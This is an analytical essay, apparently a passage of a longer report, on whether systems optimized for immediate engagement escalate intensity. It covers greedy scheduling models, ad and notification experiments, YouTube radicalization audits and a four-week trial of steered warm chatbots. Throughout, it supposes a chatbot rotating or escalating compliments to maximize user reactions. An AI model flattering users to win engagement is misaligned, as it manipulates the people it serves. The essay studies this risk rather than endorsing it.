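A greedy system always picks the item with the highest immediate reward. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the items have the same b, g and L, and satiation follows the equations without noise, the greedy system cycles through the items in a fixed order and no other schedule earns more. It can do this without planning ahead or using the values of g or L.

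A system scored on each immediate reaction is roughly a greedy system, one that picks whatever earns the most reward now. Such a system jumps straight to the highest intensity available in the adaptation-level model, but under habituation it varies what it says, because the compliment the user just heard would now earn the least.

The result can fail when items differ. Suppose the chatbot has a mild compliment with b = 10 and an extravagant one with b = 14, and L and g are as before. The greedy system opens with the extravagant compliment and earns 14, then 12, 11, 10.5 and so on, approaching 10 but never reaching it. The mild compliment would earn only 10, so the system never switches. If it alternated, the extravagant compliment would earn 12.67 each time and the mild one 8.67, for an average of 10.67. Repeating two extravagant compliments followed by a mild one would average about 10.95.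 The mild compliment always earns less at the moment of choosing, but using it gives the extravagant one time to recover and earn more later.

Liu and colleagues' counterexample works in the same way. They give one item just enough of a lead that the greedy system shows it until the final step. Putting the weaker item second to last raises the total. They also study systems that plan several steps ahead, which can avoid the mistake, but the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A planning system must also know how quickly users tire, but it can't observe satiation directly. The algorithm they propose learns this by showing each item repeatedly before it starts to plan, which itself bores users.

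So a system that optimizes for immediate reactions will rotate among items of similar strength and overuse an item that is much stronger than the rest. With L = 4 and g = 0.5, "much stronger" means at least 4 points stronger.

In the equations, strengthening the compliments doesn't reduce the benefit of rotating them, which weakens the case for variety. Four compliments with b = 12 score 11.73 each in rotation, more than any row of the table, so a system that could strengthen its compliments without any drawback would do both. But this would be a one-time rise. Two extra points of b add two points whether the user is fresh or tired, so fading responses give the system no additional reason to keep raising the intensity.

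### What Google learned about ads

Companies have tested, mostly with advertisements and notifications, whether supplying less can benefit them. Google's work on search ads used the most careful methods. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) wanted to measure "ads blindness", a decline in people's tendency to click on them, and its opposite, "ads sightedness".

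A long A/B test mixes two effects. Users who see more ads behave differently partly because today's page has more ads, and partly because months of such pages have changed their habits. The change in habits is usually the smaller effect, and seasonal swings in the immediate effect can hide it. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to separate the two by statistical modelling, so they changed the experiment.

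Their main method was to end the test by showing both groups identical pages, so that any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned earlier. This meant waiting months for an answer. To follow the learning as it happened, they also picked a new group each day from browsers that had otherwise seen the normal pages, and showed it the changed pages for that day only. These one-day users saw the same kind of page that day as the long-exposed users, so a difference between them reflected their earlier exposure.

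Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. Based on these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The researchers say this was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures.

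The curves look like habituation, but their direction fits better with users learning whether ads are worth their attention. In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and O'Brien found that the effect of exposure depended on the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were. Users who had encountered good ads became more willing to click. If repetition alone were wearing users out, more exposure would always mean fewer clicks.

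Two other large experiments suggest that the benefit of supplying less depends on what the company removes. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners who heard more ads listened for fewer hours, and the effect was three times as large as a month-long test would have shown. If people had simply become used to the interruptions, the effect should have shrunk. But Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied 3.3 million US users of a search engine, some of whom saw less prominent ads than usual, and found that users at the margin preferred more advertising, judging by their behaviour. Unlike an ad that interrupts a song, an ad beside search results may be what the person was looking for.

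### Fewer notifications

Notifications are closer to a chatbot's compliments, since they are meant to provoke an immediate reaction. *Evaluating for the long term* describes an experiment of more than a year in which Facebook sent people only the relevant notifications. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A company that had stopped the test after two weeks would have kept the extra notifications.

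Habituation could explain this. When most alerts are trivial, people stop reacting to any of them, and they could slowly start reacting again once the trivial ones stop. But the filter changed the quality of notifications as well as their number, so users may have learned that alerts were now worth opening, much as Google's users did with ads. The review also gives no figures for the initial fall or the later rise.

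Instagram, which Meta also owns, ran a test that isolates quantity better. Meta (2022) describes a daily digest notification that lists new stories from a user's friends. A model that predicted clicks had been sending most digests to people who used the app a lot and would have seen the stories anyway. Engineers therefore dropped each digest at random with a probability of 50% and measured the difference the digest made:

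value of sending = chance the user is active if Instagram sends it − chance the user is active if Instagram drops it

Instagram trained a second model to predict this difference and sent digests only where it was large. It then sent far fewer digests, and engagement held steady. This shows that many of the notifications were redundant, but it doesn't show that users recovered from habituation, since engagement didn't rise.

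Instagram later tried to rotate the notifications it sends. According to Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025), ranking by predicted engagement can produce a stream of notifications about one friend or one part of the app, which people find spammy and which may lead them to turn notifications off. The new system reduces a notification's score for each way it resembles a recent one. If the penalties were 40% for repeating a friend and 20% for repeating a format, a notification that did both would keep 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of its score.

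Meta reports, again without figures, that Instagram now sends significantly fewer notifications and that people click on a larger share of them. Some of that increase could be automatic, because removing the least appealing notifications raises the average click rate even if nobody reacts differently to the rest. It is more telling that Meta had to add the penalty by hand. A greedy system rotates only if its estimate of the current response accounts for satiation, and a recent click on a friend's story seems mainly to have made Instagram's models more likely to send another.

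### Less sensational material

Ads and notifications vary in number more than in intensity. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that bear more closely on intensity. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid in style. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months watch time had recovered and was above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users by removing some of the quality terms from its ranking. Removing the terms that held back clickbait and ad-filled sites had the most effect. After a month these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

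Both results favour milder material over a long enough period, and a company that looked only at the first few weeks of either would be misled. Variety also has some direct support. *Evaluating for the long term* mentions a YouTube experiment that made home page recommendations more diverse. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months.

Most of the practitioners behind the same review think that short-term gains rarely become long-term losses, and that published examples exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months may be too short to reveal a reversal, though, since YouTube reported its reversal at three months and Facebook's appeared after a year or two. Supplying more can also have a lasting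 benefit. When Pinterest added badges, the small marks on an app that signal something new, the number of daily users rose by 7%. The effect later faded to 2.5% as people partly stopped responding to the badges, but it never became negative.

### Novelty can run out

The number of items needed for rotation depends on how long each takes to recover. If compliments took more than three weeks to recover, as the overplayed song chorus did, a chatbot that gave ten a day would need more than 200 different ones.

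The compliments would also have to be different enough, since a user may hear "what a sharp question" and "what a clever question" as the same compliment. Liu and colleagues' model treats the items as independent, but it can be extended so that each showing of one compliment adds a fraction c of the usual satiation to the other. With c = 0.5, two compliments in rotation yield 7.33 each rather than 8.67, which is less than the 8 that the single stronger compliment yields. The two strategies tie at c = 0.25, so a modest amount of spillover is enough to make intensity the better choice.

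Novelty may wear out across a whole population as well. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured how long topics stay popular. A hashtag stayed among Twitter's fifty most popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They found a similar trend in other records, including books and cinema ticket sales. In their mathematical model, topics compete for a limited amount of attention, and each one grows because people imitate one another and declines as it becomes stale. The model reproduces the shorter periods of popularity when people produce and consume content faster, because each topic then uses up its share of attention sooner.

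This is a problem for a strategy based on novelty, because everyone moves through new items faster and each one holds attention for less time. But in the model, the change comes from the volume of content, not from people losing their capacity to enjoy new things. The study also measured how long topics lasted, not how extreme they were or how individuals responded to them. It gives a reason to expect faster turnover, whether or not the material gets stronger.

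### Rotation can lead to stronger items

A system that seeks variety has to draw on a wide range of material, and some of it will be more intense than anything the user has seen. Someone who watches only cookery videos may never see a furious political rant unless a recommender shows them one for variety. In the example with the mild and the extravagant compliment, the best of the schedules used the extravagant one two-thirds of the time. If the chatbot had only had mild compliments to choose from, rotating them would not have raised the intensity.

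What happens next depends on how the user reacts to the stronger item. If it resets what they are used to, as in the adaptation-level model, the cookery videos will seem duller afterwards. If they grow fonder of it, preference amplification can take over. Direct evidence that variety has this effect is lacking, but Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model a related problem. In their model every item has some lasting value to the user, which they call enrichment, and some immediate pull, which they call temptation. The user picks the item with the highest

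w · enrichment + (1 − w) · temptation

where w is the weight the user gives to lasting value. Suppose w is 0.3. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 scores 3.8, and a gossip clip with the numbers reversed scores 6.2. The user would have watched the documentary if it had been the only video on offer. Adding the clip gives them more variety and a worse evening.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that a recommender serving the user's interests should sometimes leave out a tempting item, and should recommend nothing to a student who ought to be revising for an exam. The users in their model never tire of a type of content, so it provides no evidence on whether habituation causes escalation. It does show that the advantages of rotating content depend on which items are available to recommend.

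### When each strategy wins

In the rebounding model, the comparison between variety and strength comes down to one inequality. Rotating among n equal items beats repeating a single item that is stronger by d points if

d < L × [g ÷ (1 − g) − gⁿ ÷ (1 − gⁿ)]

With L = 4 and g = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.67 for two items and 3.73 for four, and it can't exceed 4 for any number of items, so a long list of compliments is not much better than a short one. Rotation helps little if users recover almost completely between replies, because there is little satiation to avoid. With g = 0.1, for example, a second compliment is worth only 0.4 points, and a small increase in strength is worth more.

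Stronger items do worse if they also tire people faster. A compliment with b = 12 and L = 6 settles at 6, no better than the plain one. Findings on pleasure and on reflexes conflict over whether intense stimuli have this drawback, so the answer may differ between a rant, a joke and a compliment.

Rest is harder to justify than rotation, because a reply without a compliment adds nothing. With g = 0.5 and only one compliment, using it in every second reply averages 4.33 per reply, compared with 6 for using it every time. Rest is better when satiation lingers. With g = 0.8, constant use settles at −6 per reply, so the user would rather have no compliment at all. The best regular schedule then uses the compliment in every third reply and averages 1.93 per reply. A system that can show something else in the gaps has even less reason to repeat the same compliment.

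The period over which the company measures results can outweigh all of this. In the tests at YouTube and Facebook, the more sensational ranking was ahead after three or four weeks. An optimizer would have kept that ranking if it were scored weekly but dropped it if it were scored yearly.

Whether variety is enough also depends on what the user has tired of. If it is the phrase "what a sharp question", a different compliment of equal warmth will restore the response without the chatbot becoming more effusive. If it is the warmth itself, new phrases of equal warmth won't help, and the response will return only with a warmer reply or after a period of cooler ones. An experimenter could separate the two by waiting until users stop reacting to one compliment, then giving half of them a new one of the same warmth and the other half a warmer version of the old one.

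## Do recommender systems escalate, or do users seek stronger content?

If someone's recommendations grow more extreme over a year, they may have tired of milder videos and the recommender may have adapted, or they may have wanted extreme videos all along and only later found them. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, favour the second explanation for political video. They argue that what people watch depends on what creators supply and what audiences demand, and that the recommendation algorithm mostly matches the two.

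The supply of political video grew because YouTube made it cheap to produce and possible to earn a living from. One person with a webcam can make an hour of video in about an hour. Viewers can support the creator through monthly donations or "super chats", which are payments to have a message read out during a live stream. A small, devoted audience can provide enough income, so creators can make a career of expressing opinions that no television channel would carry.

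They think demand for far-right videos may largely have existed before the videos did. Unemployment, isolation and a sense of powerlessness all make people more receptive to far-right ideas, and some of these people had plenty of free time and few programmes that matched their opinions. Horta Ribeiro (2019) discusses an early draft of the paper, which called the opposing view the "Zombie Bite" theory. On that theory, an algorithm built to maximize viewing time learned to show people far-right videos, which radicalized them.

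Munger and Phillips sorted 35 right-wing channels into conservatives, an openly white nationalist "alt-right", and an "alt-lite" in between, which enjoys offending progressives but mostly stops short of open white nationalism. Views of all three groups rose from 2013 to 2016. From mid-2017, views of alt-lite and alt-right videos fell steeply, even though these channels uploaded more than before, while views of conservative videos kept growing or levelled off. YouTube began demoting far-right videos only in January 2019, so that change can't explain the fall. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers had watched far-right channels because they were the closest match to conservative video on the site, and left once there were more conservative channels to choose from. If the recommender had kept pushing its audience toward stronger material, views should have shifted from conservative videos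 to far-right ones.

The view counts are totals for whole groups of channels, though, so they can't show whether a minority moved further right while the majority left. Alt-right videos still received unusually many comments per view, which suggests that a committed core of viewers remained. When Munger and Phillips counted again in May 2020, older conservative videos had gained so many views that the earlier trends were hard to see. They also accept that changes to the algorithm before 2019 might have reduced far-right viewing, and that far-right videos may radicalize their most enthusiastic viewers.

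### The amplification paradox

Bots that accept every recommendation tend to drift toward extreme videos, yet records of real viewing suggest that people mostly reach such videos by other routes. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain how both can be true.

The simulation has 600 users, ranging from very left-wing to very right-wing, and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. Centrist videos are the most numerous and have some value to most users. Far-left and far-right videos are highly valuable to a few users and nearly worthless to everyone else. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which means that it suggests what similar people have watched. For each user it finds the ten others with the most similar histories, whom we can call neighbours, and scores every video the user hasn't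 seen:

score = total similarity of the neighbours who watched it ÷ total similarity of all the neighbours

If there were only three neighbours, with similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a video that the first and last had watched would score 0.7.

When the simulated users clicked at random, as a bot might, they saw more and more far-left and far-right videos wherever they started. For users who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 clicks. When users instead favoured the videos they valued, those who started in the centre seldom saw extreme videos, and on average no group watched more extreme material than it would have picked from the whole catalogue without the recommender.

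People skip videos that don't interest them, and the recommender learns from the ones they choose. Extremity matters here only because few people want extreme videos. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West expect the same pattern for any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry.

The researchers tried only one set of parameters, and they compare their result to an existence proof, which shows that an explanation is possible, not that it is correct. The larger limitation for the question of escalation is that the simulated users' tastes never change. A user gets as much from the sixtieth centrist video as from the first, so the model rules out habituation.

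In other simulations, such as Davidson and Ye's *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), each video a user watches can shift their opinion. Populations that started out neutral were more likely to polarize, while those already polarized did not become more polarized. Davidson and Ye also describe a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues with a feedback loop in which recommendations made opinions more extreme and extreme opinions raised engagement. As in preference amplification, persuasion drives these changes, and the users in these models don't get bored.

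Simulated recommenders don't reliably supply variety either. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the range of items each user consumed narrowed over time with every recommender tested, however often users followed the recommendations. A feed that narrows this way gives people less chance to recover from what they have just seen. Simulations can't show whether real users would then want stronger items or leave.

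### Movement between YouTube communities

The best-known evidence that real people move toward extreme material comes from Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019). *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* draws on more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. The channels belonged to mainstream media, the alt-right, the alt-lite and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views.

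To see whether people moved to alt-right videos, the researchers took everyone who had commented on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos but not on alt-right ones, and looked for the same accounts in later years. Of the commenters from 2017 they could trace, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, had commented on alt-right videos by 2018. Roughly 8% had commented on just one or two such videos, compared with about 4% of people who had previously commented only on mainstream media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos.

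This is good evidence of movement, but the study followed people in only one direction, so it doesn't show how many alt-right commenters drifted back. Nor does it show why people moved, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. If habituation were the cause, people should respond less to the milder videos before or as they move on. Yet in 2018 about half of the people commenting on alt-right channels were also commenting on the milder ones, which looks more like a broadening of interests than a loss of interest in the milder videos. But comments are a crude measure of response, and people may well keep commenting out of habit or loyalty after they have come to enjoy the videos less.

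The researchers separately examined more than two million recommendations that they collected without personalization between May and July 2019. They simulated a viewer who starts at an alt-lite channel and follows five recommendations. The viewer came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when following YouTube's suggestions of related channels, and about once in 2,000 when following suggested videos.

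The study's comments date from 2018 and earlier, but its recommendations date from after YouTube began demoting far-right videos in January 2019. The study found almost no route through recommended videos in mid-2019, but this doesn't show that there was none when those commenters moved. Personalization might also have changed the available routes in either period.

### What YouTube recommends to bots

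Later audits personalized the recommendations by giving bot accounts a history. The 2022 preprint of one such audit describes two earlier tests that used accounts with no history. About 5% of the paths in one test and 16% in the other led from moderate to extreme channels. The preprint argues that such tests probably underestimate the problem, because an account with no history never triggers the feedback between what a person watches and what YouTube recommends next.

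The published version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), used 100,000 bots to test YouTube after the 2019 changes. The bots first watched videos with a particular political leaning and then followed the recommendations. YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched the account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match became closer as the bots followed more recommendations. The average recommendation didn't become meaningfully more extreme. But a growing share, especially for far-right accounts, came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. This share never exceeded 2.5%, though more than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

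In a summary from UC Davis, Wojcieszak says that the algorithm doesn't shield people from other political views, but that right-leaning users often get recommendations from channels that promote extremism or conspiracy theories. Dolan (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests*, reports on another audit from 2023, in which recommendations tended to lead accounts toward the political centre, faster from the far right than from the far left. The two findings are compatible because an account can move toward the centre on average and still receive conspiracy videos.

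The closest these audits come to showing escalation is a rising share of problematic channels. However, bots have no reactions that could weaken with repetition. They may trigger a recommender's learned prediction that people who have watched ten mild videos will want a stronger one, but they can't show whether boredom is the reason people want it. Bots also follow recommendations that a person would ignore. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West argue that this makes audits a poor guide to how often people get drawn into extreme material.

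### What people choose to watch

Annie Chen and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults in 2020 and published the results in 2023. A small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist and "alternative" channels. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links to them from other websites. Nonsubscribers rarely saw recommendations for the channels and rarely followed the ones they saw.

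These results fit the supply-and-demand view, but they don't explain how the subscribers first came to want such videos. Someone YouTube had led to an extremist channel in 2017 would appear in the 2020 data as a loyal subscriber with high resentment. Subscribing also prompts further recommendations, which makes it hard to separate a person's choice from the algorithm's influence.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) describes another 2021 study, which followed viewers over many months. On average, they didn't watch more radical videos over time or as a session went on. If recommendations had escalated quickly for most viewers, longer sessions should have contained more extreme videos. People who watched a lot of radical material on YouTube also tended to seek it out elsewhere.

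Other evidence of demand doesn't depend on a single platform. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research on the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social media site. Its users replaced the conspiracy content they had lost with similar content from other sites, so their overall consumption hardly changed.

### Bots that copy real people

Viewing records don't show what a person would have watched without recommendations. To estimate this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran bots in groups of four. They chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right material.

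For each history, all four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, taking either the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The researchers scored each video by the partisanship of its channel and calculated

preference = partisanship of the person's own viewing − partisanship of the recommended viewing

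A positive number means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The estimates were 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. It didn't change meaningfully over the 60 videos, so the bots that followed recommendations didn't gradually catch up with the people they had copied.

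The researchers looked separately at people who had just watched several far-right videos in a row. After bursts of three or four such videos, people went on to watch more partisan material than bots that followed YouTube's recommendations. The partisan viewing that often follows these bursts therefore reflected a change in people's interests, not an overreaction by the recommender, and the recommendations changed more slowly than people's own viewing did.

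In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history contained 30 videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for bots with the longer history, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. So a person who loses interest in extreme videos can clear them from the sidebar fairly quickly by watching something else.

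These results describe desktop YouTube in early 2023. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, which the company says cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that outsiders cannot recreate the older version to test it. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Psychological research on recovery suggests that the time between exposures matters a great deal, and a recommender might respond to such gaps too.

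The calculation also counts habituation as preference. Suppose a man watches mildly angry political commentary for a year, stops reacting to it and starts looking for something angrier. The bot that copies him watches the angrier videos because he did, while the others follow milder recommendations. The formula correctly attributes the angrier videos to his choice, but he chose them because he had got used to the milder ones. YouTube may also have recommended some of the videos he originally watched. The study is strong evidence that the current recommender doesn't push typical users beyond what they choose themselves, and weaker evidence that their choices formed independently of it.

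### Experiments with real viewers

The largest direct test on people so far measured attitudes rather than boredom. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Naijia Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and altered YouTube's recommendations to make them either balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' opinions on the policies in question.

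The result makes it less likely that a short run of partisan recommendations changes the average viewer's opinions much. However, the experiments tested only brief exposure, and people could lose interest in calm discussions of a policy without changing their views on it. The experiments are therefore relevant to whether recommendations harm people by changing their opinions, but they provide little evidence on whether fading responses lead a system to supply stronger material.

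### TikTok and other short-video feeds

Most audits studied YouTube as a site that offers a list of videos. TikTok and similar apps play a stream instead, so a user can skip a video only after it has started. In the simulation by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, passing over unwanted content protects users. That protection may be weaker in a stream, though the app can also use a quick swipe to adjust its recommendations.

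In a 2025 audit of TikTok, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 experiments with bot accounts during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They trained each account on either Republican or Democratic videos and recorded what TikTok recommended afterwards. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did. This difference in political slant during one campaign doesn't show whether the videos became more intense the longer an account kept watching.

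A field experiment on a different short-video platform shows how a recommender can supply more of something even when no one has tired of what came before. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which celebrities told people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made these videos more likely to appear in the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in this group instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

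Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to measure how much they liked them. The reminders supplied the missing information, and the recommender then offered more celebrity content. If so, this was a one-time increase to match a taste that users already had. Someone who saw only the feeds before and after might easily conclude that users had needed a stronger stimulus.

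The experiment also shows a limit of the supply-and-demand view. A recommender can adapt only to users' reactions to what they have seen. The demand already existed, but the recommender didn't meet it until an outside intervention changed what people saw.

### Creators learn from reactions

The material a ranking algorithm ranks may change even if the algorithm doesn't. Munger (2024), in *The YouTube Apparatus*, applies the supply-and-demand view to creators, who see each video's likes and views and adapt what they make in response. These creators are optimizing too, and may be quicker than the platform to find a stronger version of whatever worked last time. Munger and Phillips give the example of "Internet bloodsports", a popular series of political debates that used conflict to attract an audience.

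The clearest evidence that reactions shape what people post comes from Twitter. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. When users received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage, they were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with 240 participants in total supported the idea that social rewards can teach people to express outrage. People also adjusted their expressions of outrage to what was normal in their network.

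Extra likes for angry posts could drive escalation, because their authors would post angrily again and competing authors would have a reason to go further. But Brady and colleagues measured how often people expressed outrage, not how extreme each expression was. In response to likes, a person could go from one angry post in ten to five in ten without any single post getting angrier. The study also doesn't show that readers had stopped reacting to milder anger.

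One finding suggests that the process can level off. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, feedback on individual posts had less influence on whether people expressed it. They seem to have relied more on what everyone around them was doing. That could keep outrage stable, but if the norm shifts, the whole group could shift with it. To tell which is more common, researchers would need to measure how the norm changes and how strongly people react to it, as well as looking at individual users' tweets.

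### Why extremity is the wrong measure

The same increase in extreme videos can have several causes, and they differ mainly in what happens to a person's response to milder ones.

| Explanation | What happens to intensity | What happens to the response to milder videos |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Keeps rising | Fades before each rise |
| One-time rise | Rises, then holds steady | Needn't fade |
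| Preference amplification | Keeps rising | Needn't fade |
| Self-selection | Follows the user's own searches and subscriptions | May or may not fade |

Most audits measure something like the middle column, usually over a few dozen videos, and nothing in the right-hand one. A rising line in such a study could mean either escalation or preference amplification. If the study ends before the line levels off, it could also mean a one-time rise.

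Self-selection is also compatible with habituation. A viewer may get used to mild videos and look for stronger ones without an algorithm's help. The supply-and-demand view would then be right that viewers chose the videos themselves, and habituation would explain why their demand kept changing. The evidence that users choose most of the extreme material they watch therefore counts against recommenders as the cause, but much less against habituation.

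Political extremity is not a very good measure of a video's intensity. Most of these studies rate a video by its channel's place on the political spectrum, so a calm lecture by a white nationalist counts as more extreme than a furious argument by a moderate commentator. If the moderate became angrier every month, the channel's score would stay the same. A fringe video may also attract a bored viewer because it is unfamiliar, in which case the viewer is looking for novelty and might have been equally happy with an unfamiliar video that had nothing to do with politics.

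A few studies use other measures, such as content warnings. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares how often a given warning, such as one for blood and gore, applies to 100 recommendations and to the items in the user's own history. In the film data, recommending the most popular titles increased exposure to sensitive material the most. A personalized method based on users' past ratings produced the least exposure, below the level in the users' histories. In a second dataset, random recommendations increased exposure the most, and a personalized method reduced it.

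Personalized recommendations don't automatically raise the amount of gore. But the test compares only one set of recommendations with each person's history. Nobody watched the recommended films, got used to them and returned for more recommendations, so the systems couldn't adapt to a fading response. The warnings also record only whether a film contains blood, not how much.

The YouTube studies support the narrower conclusion that, since 2019, recommendations on the desktop site have on average been less partisan than what heavy partisan viewers choose for themselves, and that following them for several dozen videos hasn't made the average video more extreme. These findings are hard to reconcile with the rapid, general push toward extremes that Tufekci described in 2018. The evidence for the years before 2019 is weaker on both sides. Many people moved from milder to more extreme communities,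 but viewing of far-right videos was already falling, and nobody can now establish what the recommender contributed.

### Long exposure and vulnerable users

A short test could easily miss a slow increase. Suppose someone watches ten videos a day and the intensity of their recommendations rises steadily by 10% over a year. Over a test of 60 videos, the rise would be less than 0.2%, far too small to notice amid the normal variation between videos. Under the adaptation-level model, a gradual increase like this might be the best strategy for a patient system with diminishing returns. The months-long viewing records are more informative, but a flat average could still combine people moving toward stronger material with others losing interest in it.

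Rare effects are also hard to detect. If escalation seriously affected one user in a thousand, a representative sample of 1,181 people would include about one of them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues partly addressed this by deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who made up only about 1% of the histories in their data. But they selected people by what they watched. A depressed teenager or an isolated adult might be more sensitive to repeated exposure yet watch no political videos, and neither the sample nor the partisanship score would reveal the effect on them.

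To find a fading response, researchers would need to know what a system showed a particular person, in what order, and how that person reacted each time, over months of use. Audits with bots record recommendations but not human reactions. Viewing records show what people clicked but usually omit the recommendations they turned down. Platforms routinely collect both recommendations and reactions for the same users, so they could see which users stopped reacting to mild videos before stronger ones arrived.

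## Do people tire of warmth and flattery from a chatbot?

Whether optimization would push chatbots to escalate depends first on whether people respond less to warmth over time. Researchers can test this more directly with chatbots than anyone has with YouTube, by giving people the same chatbot every day and asking each time what they thought of it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population, responded to chatbots of varying warmth over four weeks. Warmth lost some of its appeal during that time, and the warmest chatbot wasn't the most popular.

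### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The trial varied the chatbot's relationship-seeking, or behaviour that signals personality, feeling or personal investment in the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot makes jokes, claims to have emotions or past experiences, and gradually tells the user more about itself.

Kirk and colleagues controlled this behaviour by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. The researchers took thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one reserved, and used them to train another list of numbers, a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations makes relationship-seeking replies more likely:

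steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta makes freely available. At λ = 0 it behaves as usual, while positive values make it warmer and negative values colder. The trial used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily warmer as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. Users can often undo written instructions by asking a chatbot to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool, but strongly steered models hardly changed when the researchers tried such requests.

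Each participant received one of the five settings at random and kept it for the whole trial. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, then rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was on 100-point scales. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics and the rest UK politics. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed until the last week.

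In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots (the two positive settings) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (the two negative settings). By the twentieth session, that advantage had fallen to 4 points.

| What people rated, out of 100 | Average advantage of warm over cold chatbots | Change in the advantage over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Shrank |
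| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Grew |

General boredom with the study can't explain the shrinking advantage, since it would have affected everyone. Ratings of helpfulness also stayed stable, which suggests that people were enjoying warm chatbots less while getting the same practical value from them, rather than judging them more harshly overall.

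However, only about half of the change came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or almost 4 points. That fall is small compared with the 15 points a song can lose within a minute.

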